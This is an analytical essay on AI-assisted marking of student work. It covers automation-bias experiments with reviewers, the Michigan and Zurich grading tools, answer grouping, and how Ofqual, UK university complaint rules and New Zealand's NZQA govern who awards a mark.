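An AI that was right less than about 71% of the time would have made the tutors perform worse, and the figure for the public is almost the same. A school that buys a marking tool rarely knows how accurate the tool is on the school's own work, so it usually cannot tell whether the tool is above this threshold.

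The result suggests that a person's corrections can make marks worse, so an institution that counts overrides as proof of good oversight should check how many of them were right. It does not show that experts should just follow the machine. The tutors' average age was 22, and calling every reply effective would have scored 65%, so neither group was very good at this task alone. The two senior tutors who helped to decide the right answers did not always agree, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible professional opinions.

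When the AI gave written reasons, people followed both its good and bad advice more often, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. Tutors also took longer, spending about 10 seconds on a reply when they saw the verdict with reasons, compared with about 6 when they saw only the verdict. This is a problem for marking tools that offer a fluent explanation to help reviewers check a mark, because a reviewer may find the explanation convincing even when the mark is wrong.

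### Effort, attitude and the kind of error

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

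In marking and admissions, disagreement usually takes more work than agreement. A reviewer using GRADE could accept a low score after a short check but had to do a full review to challenge it. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that reviewers under this rule will challenge fewer scores, including some that are wrong. An office could make the two choices take the same effort by requiring every reviewer to enter a score and a short reason.

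People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors in this experiment. This can be consistent with Megalokonomou's remark that distrust did not make the Greek teachers more vigilant, because she was describing teachers as a group, while Beck and colleagues compared individuals. Most teachers could distrust AI and the average teacher could still defer to it, even if the most distrustful teachers deferred least.

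The kind of error mattered even more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistake such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. If marking is similar, reviewers will readily notice that the software has scored an essay out of 20 instead of 10. They will be much worse at noticing that it has given marks to an answer that uses the right vocabulary but doesn't explain anything, as Claude Code did on the graphics exam.

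Software can also influence a mark without suggesting one. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, an experiment on AI-detection reports, teachers scored identical papers lower when the report gave a high estimate of AI-written content. They may have been penalising suspected cheating. But red highlighting on stock phrases lowered scores for language even when the estimate was low, which is harder to justify. Any tool that highlights parts of a student's work before the teacher reads it could have a similar effect.

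### Which kinds of checking the results count against

The evidence is strongest against having a person see a mark or recommendation and then approve or change it. Judging by the Greek teachers, a reviewer who finds an error may correct only part of it. The résumé experiment is also a warning for admissions offices, because a biased recommendation can decide a close case even when each choice looks reasonable on its own. Naming a person as the final decision-maker does not solve either problem.

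A second human marker who can see the first marker's number has much the same problem. Teachers in Greece missed the fair mark by a wide margin even when they thought the mark they were shown came from a colleague. A reviewer who sees the original mark on appeal could be influenced in the same way, though the student's complaint may have the opposite effect. None of the experiments included an appeal, so they cannot show which influence is stronger.

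They also did not test having a person mark first and see the software's mark only afterwards. This order would probably work better if the system locked the person's mark before showing the software's, because people cannot anchor on a number they have not seen.

The experiments also didn't test random second readings, committees that discuss a case, or reviewers who get regular feedback on their mistakes. Any of these might do much better than a stranger answering a short survey. To find out, an exam board could repeat the Greek experiment with its own staff. It could put 100 scripts with deliberately wrong marks into the reviewers' normal work, count how many they correct, and remove those scripts before issuing results. If reviewers corrected 50, their true correction rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. Giving the same scripts to other reviewers without any mark would show how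 much of the failure was due to anchoring.

Conscientious people may avoid the problem by doing all the grading themselves. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked participants to oversee an AI that had graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. One pointed out that they still had to read and assess everything. Grading every test is probably the most reliable way to find the AI's mistakes, but it takes at least as long as working without the AI, so saving time requires checking fewer tests or making each one quicker to read.

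## Michigan and Zurich: tools that sort and highlight while a person marks

Software can speed up marking by finding the relevant sentences in an answer or by putting similar answers side by side. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Zurich have built tools that do this and tried them on real coursework and exams. A person decides the final mark with both tools, but Michigan's shows the marker its own assessment of each criterion, while Zurich's hides it.

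### How FeedbackWriter works

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes FeedbackWriter, a tool for commenting on essays in a large introductory economics course at Michigan. One assignment asks students to analyse either a minimum price for almond milk or a tax on farmers' water, at a time when more people prefer oat milk. The instructor supplies about 35 criteria, one of which is to identify almond milk and oat milk as "substitutes in consumption".

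For each criterion, the tool uses GPT-4o to do three things:

1. Find the sentences in which the student tries to meet the criterion, which the tool highlights.
2. Judge whether the criterion is met, which the tool shows as a coloured checkbox.
3. Draft a comment, which praises the student if the criterion is met and otherwise asks a guiding question.

The teaching assistant can move the highlight, reverse the judgement or ask for another draft. Scores and comments to the student start empty, so for each comment they have to insert the draft, insert a stock comment from earlier years or write a new one. But the judgement is already filled in, so it stays unchanged whether the teaching assistant agrees with it or never looks at it.

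If a student writes only that the two milks are "substitutes", the AI often accepts the answer, but the instructors would not. An assistant who notices can reverse the AI's judgement, insert the drafted question and add a hint, such as "What kind of substitutes are they?"

### Better revisions in the same time

The trial ran from January to April 2025 with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The researchers randomly chose which assistants and their class sections would use FeedbackWriter for the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. The other assistants had the same screen layout, criteria and stock comments, but no AI. Students wrote a draft, received comments and revised it.

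| | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, first draft | 47% | 50% |
| Average score, revised draft | 69% | 67% |
| Average score, economics test after revising | 59% | 56% |
| Comments per first draft, essay one | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments per first draft, essay two | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |

After adjusting for the first draft and other factors, Lu and colleagues estimate that AI suggestions raised the revised draft's score by five percentage points, or about two more criteria met. They give the effect size as 0.50 and compare it to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. That looks too high, because revised drafts had a standard deviation of 17 points. Five points is about 0.29 standard deviations, which would move a student to about the 61st percentile. They may have calculated the 0.50 using the smaller variation that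 remains after the adjustments.

GPT-4o also produced the scores in the first two rows, judging the drafts in the same way as it had for the assistants. If it wrongly required a particular phrase, its comment would prompt the student to add the phrase, and the student would then score higher for adding it. Students whose assistants had no AI would not get that prompt. A human expert checked 2,100 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 84.6%, which suggests they are generally accurate but doesn't rule out an advantage for one group.

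People graded the economics test without knowing which group each student was in, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* nevertheless suggests that the tool can improve learning outcomes. The trial supports the narrower claim that students revised their essays better. Each essay gave them only one chance to practise most of the ideas, so a lasting effect would have been hard to detect.

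The assistants spent about as long on each essay with the tool as without it, but they wrote fuller comments when they used it. The tool therefore helps a department that wants better feedback, but not one that wants to cut marking hours.

### What the assistants kept, and whether it affected marks

The assistants wrote 6,121 comments with FeedbackWriter. About 51% began as an AI draft and 22% as a stock comment, and the assistants edited 806 comments after inserting them. They often added a hint or pointed to a particular sentence. When a student had misunderstood a basic concept, the assistants sometimes replaced several comments with one. The tool drafted a comment for each of nearly 25,000 criteria, and the assistants used about one draft in eight. The unused drafts were not necessarily bad, because few students would want 35 comments on an essay.

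Lu and colleagues report that the assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and changed 11.3%, or 2,747. But the paper's average counts per essay imply only about 2,000 changes, or 8%. Both rates of change are lower than the 15.4% rate at which the expert disagreed with the same system. If the expert was right and the checked essays were typical, the assistants left at least a quarter of the AI's errors uncorrected, even if every change was correct.

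Assistants changed about 4.6 judgements per essay on the first assignment and 0.7 on the second. The researchers credit clearer criteria for the drop. For example, where an instruction was to explain why a public good has "free-riders", they had added that these are people who benefit without paying. This is plausible, but different assistants used the tool on the second assignment, and they may have been less willing to challenge it. Separate accuracy figures for the two assignments would help to distinguish between these explanations.

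In interviews, the assistants said they made up their own minds before checking the AI's judgement. Nobody can confirm this, since the judgement was on the screen from the start. They also said the AI was usually too strict, which they preferred because they would look for anything it marked as missing but might move on if it marked a criterion as met. That is a good argument for making such a tool strict, provided that busy markers do look.

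The trial was designed to test comments, and marks on first drafts did not count. But the assistants also used the tool to grade the revised drafts, where marks did count. All the assistants said in interviews that they used the tool's judgements to assign scores, so the AI probably affected some students' marks. The trial does not show whether the AI made those marks more accurate.

Scores varied less between assistants who used the AI. Before the trial, two assistants had interpreted "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution" differently: one expected the student to explain why the solution would work, and the other only expected the student to name a solution. A tool that applies one interpretation will bring their scores closer together, but the scores will be too high if it applies the lenient interpretation and the instructor wanted the strict one.

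### Zurich's hidden scores

The University of Zurich's *Grading Platform* describes a tool that hides the AI's scores from the marker. The software can draft criteria, which a lecturer revises and approves. The criteria are meant to be small and measurable. In a finance exam, for example, "explains moral hazard well" might become one point for defining it and one for giving an example. The software then highlights the passages relevant to each criterion, using a different colour for each, without indicating whether they meet it.

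A language model also scores every answer on every criterion, but the software uses these scores only to arrange the answers. If $a_i$ is the list of scores for the answer in position $i$, the software looks for an order that keeps

$$\sum_i d(a_i, a_{i+1})$$

small, where $d$ is the distance between two lists. Similar answers therefore appear one after another, and the marker still reads each one. When the marking is finished, the software identifies answers whose human marks do not fit its groups of similar answers, so that a lecturer can look at them again.

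According to the University of Zurich's *Evaluation*, lecturers tried the platform on exams from January to June 2024. Three groups used it to mark real exams, one in finance with 200 students and two in political science with 130 and 100. Lecturers in law and mathematics only tested it on 12 law exams and 150 mathematics answers that they had marked elsewhere.

Interviews in the University of Zurich's *Qualitative Analysis* suggest that the highlighting worked unevenly. The law lecturer found it very helpful for long answers, the political scientists were pleasantly surprised, and the finance graders found it inconsistent. The feedback also included a request that a search for "spezialpräventiv" find the noun "Spezialprävention", so some highlighting apparently still depended on a word's exact form. Finance graders particularly liked seeing similar answers together when students could earn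 full credit by arguing from either moral hazard or adverse selection.

The AI's hidden scores agreed with human marks more than 80% of the time in most tests, but tended to be more lenient. The University of Zurich's *Quantitative Analysis* found that GPT-4o was too generous to weak answers in particular, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more balanced.

Michigan's assistants found GPT-4o too strict. Michigan's instructions may explain the difference, because they told the model to count a criterion as met only if every required element was present and accurate. A department therefore cannot assume that a model will be as strict or lenient with the department's criteria as it was elsewhere. Both sets of results come from older models, and Zurich's project funding ended in 2024.

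The pilots' most useful finding may be that a better workflow and structured criteria already helped, compared with marking in the university's usual exam software. One lecturer called computer grading of exams a waste of time and resources, but saw value in tools that improve the workflow. Unlike Michigan, Zurich did not compare its platform with and without AI. Much of what the lecturers liked may therefore have come from marking one question at a time against small criteria, which does not require a language model.

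The University of Zurich's *Learnings and Resources* says that platforms with AI assistance could significantly reduce correction time. The evaluation supports this with lecturers' impressions rather than measured marking times. Michigan's trial did measure marking times, and the AI suggestions did not reduce them.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Small criteria also make it possible to ask a model about each one separately. *AI as Essay Grader*, from the Technical University of Munich, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gave an essay similar scores on all criteria, based on a general impression of it. The newer o1 model distinguished between criteria better. In Zurich's tests, the small model GPT-4o-mini did well with one criterion at a time but struggled with a long list, while larger models could handle the whole list.

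Zurich's method did not fully separate the judgements, because each request included the earlier criteria and their scores. If the model had scored the first two criteria too high, it might have done the same on the third. Leaving out the earlier scores removes this problem, and separate requests weakened the halo effect in Sunkavalli's audit.

Judging each criterion separately also causes problems when one part of an answer depends on another. Suppose a student misidentifies the market failure in a news article and then proposes a sensible remedy for the failure they named. A model given only the criterion about the remedy may reject the remedy because it does not fit the article, and the student then loses marks twice for one mistake. Markers often have a policy on this, but someone has to write it into the criteria for the software to follow it.

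### Marking a whole group at once

Zurich's markers read every answer, which limits how much time they can save. A faster method is to sort the answers into groups and give one mark to each group. Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende tested this in *Powergrading* (2013) on ten questions from the US citizenship exam, with 698 answers to each. They trained software to estimate how alike two answers were, and sorted the answers to each question into ten groups with five subgroups each. A marker could mark a whole group right or wrong, then change the mark of any subgroup that did not fit.

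After an answer key and three well-chosen actions by a marker, correcting every remaining error would have taken about 30 more actions on average. The question about what the first ten amendments are called needed only one or two, while "What did the Declaration of Independence do?" needed between 80 and 145, depending on which human grader's marks counted as right. These figures come from simulations in which the marker always chose the most useful action, but a real marker would not know where all the remaining errors were. In *Divide and Correct*, Brooks, Vanderwende and Jacobs later found that 25 teachers marked substantially faster and gave more feedback when the answers were grouped.

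Suppose 200 students explain in a sentence why ice floats on water, for two marks, and the software sorts their answers into 12 groups. Two of the groups might look like this:

| Typical answer | Answers in group | Group's mark | One wrongly grouped answer | Mark it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ice is less dense than water." | 70 | 2 | "Water is less dense than ice." | 0 |
| "Ice is lighter than water." | 25 | 0 | "Ice is lighter than the same volume of water." | 2 |

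The teacher makes 12 decisions instead of 200. But one student gets two marks for a reversed explanation and another gets none for a correct one, and the teacher may never see either answer. If the teacher reads five random answers from the group of 70 before marking it, the chance of seeing the reversed one is only 7%. Checking the least typical answers in each group may not help either, because the reversed answer uses the same words as the others.

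When Basu and colleagues' software marked each answer by its similarity to the key, it contradicted a unanimous verdict by three human graders on 4.5% of answers. Most of these were correct answers that it marked wrong, often because the student had paraphrased. It also accepted some wrong answers, such as "speaker of the senate" for "speaker of the house". The software marked these answers individually, so the error rate for groups could be higher or lower.

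Newer language models are better at recognising paraphrases. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. At that rate, 12 of the 200 answers about ice would be in the wrong group. But those audited answers came from language models, and the most common error was separating long-winded refusals that belonged together. When the software splits a group, the teacher usually just has one more decision to make. Students are at risk when the software groups their answers with ones that mean something different, and the 94% figure does not show how often that would happen.

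Student answers are probably harder to group, especially wrong ones. *Uncovering Measurement Biases in LLM Embedding Spaces* examined the lists of numbers with which language models represent a text's meaning. The more wrong a student's answer was, the less its numbers resembled those of other answers with the same misconception. *Anna Karenina Strikes Again* (2024) had earlier named this pattern after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. In *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy* (2025), all the tested models misclassified the same 66 answers to three questions, which the paper attributes to the large share of answers that occur only once.

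*Reducing Annotation Efforts in Supervised Short Answer Scoring* found that the grouping methods it tested worked mainly for very short answers and not for answers of several sentences. Grouping therefore suits questions with a few common answers much better than essays.

Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2025), in *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, tried a related method in which a person marks 15 answers to a question and software marks the rest. If an answer's similarity to the model answer is $s$, its predicted mark is

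$$f(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-(s-s_i)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the human mark for the $i$th marked answer, $s_i$ is that answer's similarity to the model answer, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weights fall. The marked answers closest in similarity count most. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.717 on a scale from 0 to 5, but it was 1.18 on one question and 0.34 on another where nearly everyone had full marks.

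This method gives the same mark to two answers that are equally similar to the model answer, even if they say different things. Desmarais and colleagues say the next step is to find out which automatic marks a person needs to check. Until someone can identify those marks reliably, Zurich's approach is safer because it groups similar answers but has a person read each one, although a marker who has just accepted ten similar answers may skim the eleventh.

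### Changing the criteria halfway through

Reading similar answers together often reveals that the criteria don't cover something. In Gradescope, a marking tool owned by Turnitin, instructors mark one question at a time and build up the criteria as they go, according to Turnitin's *Design Principles of AI-Assisted Grading*. Software can also ask about the gaps. Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, built a system called GradeHITL that does this in four steps:

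1. GPT-4o marks a set of answers that people have already marked.
2. It writes questions about unclear criteria or puzzling answers, and the system gives priority to those from answers it was least confident about.
3. An expert answers the questions, and the system keeps the replies that help it reproduce the human marks.
4. The system adds new rules to the criteria and leaves the original wording unchanged.

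The researchers tested it on six questions about teaching mathematics, with an average of 229 answers each. A version that revised the criteria without asking anyone matched the human marks on 70% to 89% of test answers, depending on the question. Asking someone raised the match rate by two to four percentage points. Each question had only about 46 test answers, so two points is about one answer, though the results are averages over three runs. Weighted kappa fell slightly on one question.

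The expert's share of the gain is also unclear, because a language model answered the questions that the system did not send to a person. The system needed about 180 human-marked answers per question to learn from. A teacher with 200 students would have almost finished marking by then, so the method makes more sense for exams with thousands of candidates.

When a teacher adds a rule partway through marking, the answers already marked need to be checked against it. Suppose the criteria for the ice question require the word "density", and after 120 answers the software prompts the teacher to decide whether "water expands when it freezes" should earn a mark. The teacher decides it should. If 5% of students gave this explanation, about six of the first 120 have zero for an answer that now earns a mark. Unless someone goes back and corrects these marks, students who gave the same explanation will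 get different marks depending on whether the teacher reached their answers before or after adding the rule.

Re-marking only the answers the software classified with low confidence would not be enough, since it may have rejected the same explanation with high confidence where a student worded it differently. Someone has to search all 120 answers. A stricter new rule also requires a full search, although taking a mark away is harder if students have already seen their results.

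Zurich advises lecturers to mark a small set first and refine the criteria before marking everything, much as exam boards do in standardisation. Its mathematics lecturer suggested reviewing the criteria after about 100 answers. This catches the common gaps in the criteria, but if 1% of students give a particular unexpected answer, there is a 37% chance that it is missing from the first 100. Even lecturers who prepare carefully therefore need a way to reopen earlier marks.

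### Whether highlighting steers the marker

Highlighting avoids anchoring markers on a suggested mark. Zurich's designers argue that it keeps AI bias out of marking because it does not propose a decision, but the software still selects which sentences to highlight as relevant, and a marker in a hurry may read little else. Highlighting also affected teachers' scores in the experiment on AI-detection reports.

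One Michigan criterion is that both consumers and producers bear the burden of a tax. If a student discusses consumers in the second paragraph and producers in the fifth, but the software highlights only the second, the answer looks incomplete. The tool makes it easy to go straight to the highlight, and a marker who does so may miss the discussion of producers that they would find by reading the whole essay.

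Michigan's assistants moved a highlight only 11 times in the trial, but they may have left many wrong ones in place. They said they used the highlights to find evidence and saw little point in correcting them once they had made a decision. They would also have had no reason to move a highlight if they didn't notice the sentence it had missed.

Neither university tested how much highlighting affects marks. A direct test would be to take essays that each contain a sentence meeting a criterion, remove the highlight from that sentence in half of them, and compare how often markers give credit. A third group of essays with no highlighting would show how often markers miss the sentence on their own.

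### What each tool records

FeedbackWriter logs when assistants open an essay, change a judgement, move a highlight or insert a comment, so a student who complains about a comment could learn whether it began as an AI draft. Like GRADE's records, the log does not show whether an assistant checked a judgement before leaving it unchanged. A button to confirm each judgement would at least record that the assistant had made a choice, but assistants would soon make the 35 extra clicks per essay automatically.

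Zurich's platform stores the human decision on each criterion, and the outlier check gives a lecturer a reason to reopen a mark. An outsider investigating the highlighting would also need to know which passages the marker saw highlighted and in what order the answers appeared. The law faculty's existing exam system could not import detailed grading decisions, so even a good record on the platform would not have reached the system where students get their feedback.

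GradeHITL's questions, replies and added rules could help explain why the criteria changed, as long as each mark is stored with the version of the criteria used to give it. For grouped answers, the log also needs to show which ones the marker opened. Otherwise, 70 students could have the same mark from one marker, with no way to tell whose answers the marker read.

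## England, New Zealand and the European Union: who must award the mark and what must be recorded

The designers of a marking tool choose what it logs, but a regulator can decide whether a person must award the mark. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, requires a person to award it. New Zealand lets software award many marks on its own. The European Union regulates the software and gives people rights over decisions about them, but does not require a person to award the mark.

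### Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker

In September 2023 Ofqual told every exam board and other awarding organisation it regulates, in writing, that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains in its policy paper on AI that its regulations call for human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks were awarded could make results unfair.

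Better software would weaken only the second reason. Ofqual allows for this by saying it needs more evidence before it could accept AI as a sole marker. But Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Software would not meet that definition however accurate it became, so Ofqual would have to change its rules before AI could mark alone.

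The 2024 policy counts software as AI only if it can go beyond its original purpose and make decisions without a person. Computer marking that follows rules fixed by human experts falls outside this definition, so Edgenuity's keyword lists probably would not have counted as AI. An exam board that used such lists would still have to meet Ofqual's general requirement to apply criteria accurately and consistently.

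Exam boards may use AI to check human marking and to train markers. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls both uses promising but describes AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Suppose software flags one examiner's marks as about three points lower than expected, and a senior examiner rereads some of the scripts. If the software is wrong, the senior examiner has wasted an hour, but no student has received a wrong mark because of it.

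Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026. Its notice, reposted for teachers of deaf students in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, said that the regulatory approach "remains the same", but the emphasis changed. The official summary of Ofqual (2024) mentioned new risks in coursework, while the updated summary mentions efficiency, productivity and growth. RM, which sells assessment software, welcomed the update in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, but noted that some countries are looking to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

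In November 2026 a dispute broke out over the use of AI in marking coursework, which teachers mark themselves. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports that guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the exam boards, lets teachers use tools such as ChatGPT to help with marking. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, called this preposterous, and Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026) adds that his school bans AI marking. JCQ replied that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking, and Ofqual repeated that AI cannot be the only marker in any regulated assessment.

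The restriction was not entirely new, since Haileybury Turnford's *JCQ updated AI rules and guidance May 2025* (2025) already told schools to ensure that teachers did not rely solely on AI. Van Reyk's best point is that an exam board that adopted a marking system would have to show that it worked for a particular qualification, but a teacher can paste coursework into any chatbot, and nobody may know how well it marks that task. Exam boards do moderate schools' marks, which should help to catch a school whose marks are generally too high, but moderation is less likely to catch a single misjudged project.

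### How much a person has to do

If software marks a thousand essays and a teacher approves every mark, the software is not the sole marker but is surely the primary one, so it matters a great deal which word the rules use. Ofqual's public statements usually say "sole". Williamson's working paper says once that using AI as a "sole or primary marker" would break the regulations, but elsewhere it too refers only to a sole marker. She calls the type and degree of human involvement needed for accountability a key regulatory question, but does not answer it.

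She worries that approval lets the person skip the thinking that marking requires, and that people may be worse at checking a mark than at giving one. The experiments in which reviewers left obvious errors in place support her. A rule would therefore be clearer if it specified what the person must do, such as entering a mark before seeing the software's.

Having the software explain its marks would not be enough either. One technique, saliency analysis, estimates how much each word contributed to the output and highlights the important ones. Suppose a history essay argues that a treaty caused a war, and the highlighted words are "treaty", "caused" and "war". An examiner would look at the same words, but they might also be highlighted if the model merely rewarded relevant vocabulary. A tester could check for this by reversing the claim, so that the war causes the treaty, and seeing whether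 the mark falls. Williamson warns that such methods can produce misleading explanations.

The e-Assessment Association (eAA) thinks the debate should move from policy to practice. In its reply to the July update, it argues that exams have never relied on a single human judgement. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure makes much the same point, but eAA uses it in favour of AI. On this view, boards should ask whether AI makes the whole marking process more accurate and fair, not whether AI is perfect. eAA also points out that the project it cites for its 91% agreement figure sent low-confidence answers to people and kept full audit trails.

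This is a good argument for trials, and Ofqual says it supports work on using AI in quality assurance, but it is a weaker argument for relaxing the rule now. An audit trail can show how a student got a wrong mark, but only if someone suspects the mark and checks. The association also says that evidence should come from real operational experience. Exam boards can get much of that by running software alongside their normal marking, without affecting anyone's results.

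### Appeals against a machine's mark

Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, gave evidence to MPs on 13 January 2026. According to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*, he said AI was not ready to be a sole marker because it still makes mistakes and its marks are hard to challenge. Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* reports his view that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got their mark. He also warned that AI marking would complicate the appeals system, which offers a second human review.

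Under Ofqual's conditions for GCSEs in England, a reviewer changes a mark only if it contains an error, which includes a mark that no marker could reasonably have given. If an examiner gives an essay 14 out of 20 and the reviewer would have given 16, the 14 stands as long as it is defensible.

It makes sense for a reviewer to defer to a trained examiner who has read the essay. If software gave the 14, the reviewer would have to decide whether to defer in the same way to a mark that nobody reached by judgement. If the reviewer defers, the student may go through the whole process without any expert deciding what the essay is worth. If the reviewer marks the essay afresh, students who appeal get a human mark while the others keep the machine's. Texas has chosen the second approach, and the chance of getting a human mark there depends partly on whether a district asks for one.

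*More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports a speech in which Bauckham said that AI can go beyond the rules people set for it, especially in cases nobody anticipated. A student with an unusual but good argument is such a case, and has one of the best reasons to appeal. Bauckham also said that AI was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy elsewhere in the qualifications system.

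Ofqual can act against exam boards that break its rules. Bauckham told MPs that Ofqual took 26 enforcement actions in 2025 (House of Commons Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

### What universities could lose

Ofqual does not regulate university degrees, and British universities have unusual protection from complaints about marks. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, cannot consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. The courts take a similar approach. A student can complain that the university lost an essay or ignored its own procedures, but not that an essay given 58 deserved 65.

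In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that AI marking puts this protection at risk. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". If the protection exists because an expert has read the work and formed a view, the university has to show that an expert did so. The OIA can investigate whether a lecturer or a model decided the mark, because that is a question of fact.

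Dickinson gives the example of an MBA student who complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to the result of an AI-detection tool. That defence works only if the marker can say they did the marking. A lecturer who saw a suggested mark of 58, skimmed the essay and clicked "approve" would have a much weaker defence.

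I think the argument is sound, but Dickinson cites no ruling on a mark openly awarded with AI's help. A university could reply that a lecturer who reads the essay properly and agrees with the model's mark has formed an academic judgement, just as if they had agreed with a colleague's. It could also say that academics used their judgement in writing the criteria. That reply is less convincing, because using judgement to write the criteria doesn't show that an expert applied them to this essay.

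If the university lost the protection, the OIA would be more likely to ask how it reached the mark than to mark the essay itself. If no academic had really judged the work, the OIA would probably recommend that one do so. This could still be expensive if the university had marked a thousand essays the same way. Dickinson notes that a first pass by AI saves time only if the lecturer doesn't redo the thinking, and that is also when the university's claim to academic judgement is weakest.

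### New Zealand: software first, people near the pass mark

New Zealand's main school qualification, the NCEA, requires students to pass literacy and numeracy tests run by the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA). According to NZQA's *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau*, its AI system, called automated text scoring, marks only the writing test, while ordinary software marks multiple-choice questions and very short answers such as numbers. A teachers' union paper described in the Otago Daily Times says that AI marks the reading and maths tests as well.

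Since May 2025, software has marked every New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) writing test that students submit digitally. People then mark the tests near the boundary between passing and failing, about 40% of the total, and their result overrides the software's. 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025) reported that there would be at least 20,000 human checks in the first round. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment Report* (2026), a technical review for NZQA, adds that a test can also go to a person when the software's confidence is low.

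The main benefit of automated scoring is speed. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* says that automated scoring and other changes brought results forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks in 2025. Schools wanted earlier results because students who fail can retake the test, and teachers need time to help them first.

Checking near the boundary works better for a test like this than for a degree essay, because there are no grades above a pass. In an invented example, the pass mark is 20 and people mark every essay the software scores from 17 to 23. An essay worth 28 that the software scores at 25 still passes. An essay worth 21 that it scores at 18 goes to a person, who can correct the result. But if the software scores that essay at 12, the student fails and nobody reads it. Unlike the automatic rescore in Texas, New Zealand's check covers both sides of the boundary, so people can correct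 generous passes as well as harsh fails.

### Checking New Zealand's figures

The union paper quotes NZQA as saying that AI marking agreed with human markers "80+%" of the time, and says this is at least as good as agreement between people. But in a March 2025 email released by NZQA, its chief executive, Grant Klinkum, put agreement between AI and people at about 80% in a pilot with around 35,000 responses. He gave higher figures, 87% and 83%, as two indications of how often people agree with one another.

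Klinkum called the human figures proxies, and they are rough. The 87% came from supervisors who checked the marking of end-of-year exams and may have seen the first mark. The 83% came from cases where students had asked for their marks to be reconsidered. The figures therefore don't support the claim that the software was better than a second person, though they don't prove it was worse.

There is also more than one 80%. For the pilot, NZQA refers to "achievement agreement", which suggests that the software and the human marker gave the same pass-or-fail result. If so, about one student in five would have got a different result without any human checks. The 79.6% that NZQA reports for the first round of 2026 measures something else, exact agreement on a single part of the criteria, such as structure or content. Each essay gets four of these scores. If matches on the four were independent,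 software and marker would agree on all of them for only

$$0.796^4 \approx 0.40,$$

or 40% of essays. The true share is probably higher, because an essay that is easy to score on one element is often easy on the others. The total scores were within one point of each other 84.5% of the time.

According to School News, Klinkum told a parliamentary committee that AI marking combined with human checks on 40% of tests gives much higher agreement than two people achieve. This is plausible, since most disagreements about passing should occur near the pass mark. Some of the agreement is automatic, though, because the human result is final on the checked tests.

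Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, evaluated a model that NZQA built itself and first used for live marking in May 2026. Their figures do not describe the commercial model that marked the 2025 tests. On essays from the first round of 2025, the in-house model's weighted kappa with human markers averaged 0.717, compared with the roughly 0.6 that they consider typical between two people.

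That is a strong result, but people had marked those essays because they were near the boundary. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the other 60%, where a large error would go unnoticed. The 2024 pilot is more useful because it predates the boundary rule, and it showed similar patterns with somewhat lower agreement. A random check like the one in Texas would show how accurately the other 60% are marked, but NZQA's public description of the marking doesn't mention one.

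The model's scores were also slightly closer to the middle than human scores. On the four-point scale, they had a standard deviation of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for human scores, mostly because the model gave a 3 to some essays that people gave a 4. This effect was much milder than in the Cambridge study of university essays, and it matters less when students can only pass or fail. The reviewers also found that, judged against human marks, the model performed comparably across gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic groups.

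### Fewer markers and the loss of expertise

According to the union paper, the number of human check markers fell from 100 in 2024 to 34 by the time the paper was written. NZQA's public accounts of its marking give neither number. RNZ (2024) reported that 186 contracted markers were working on the September 2024 round, but they were marking more than 152,200 tests of all kinds, so 100 of them could have been marking writing. A fall to 34 is at least consistent with NZQA's description, since people now mark about 40% of the writing tests and 40% of 100 markers would be 40.

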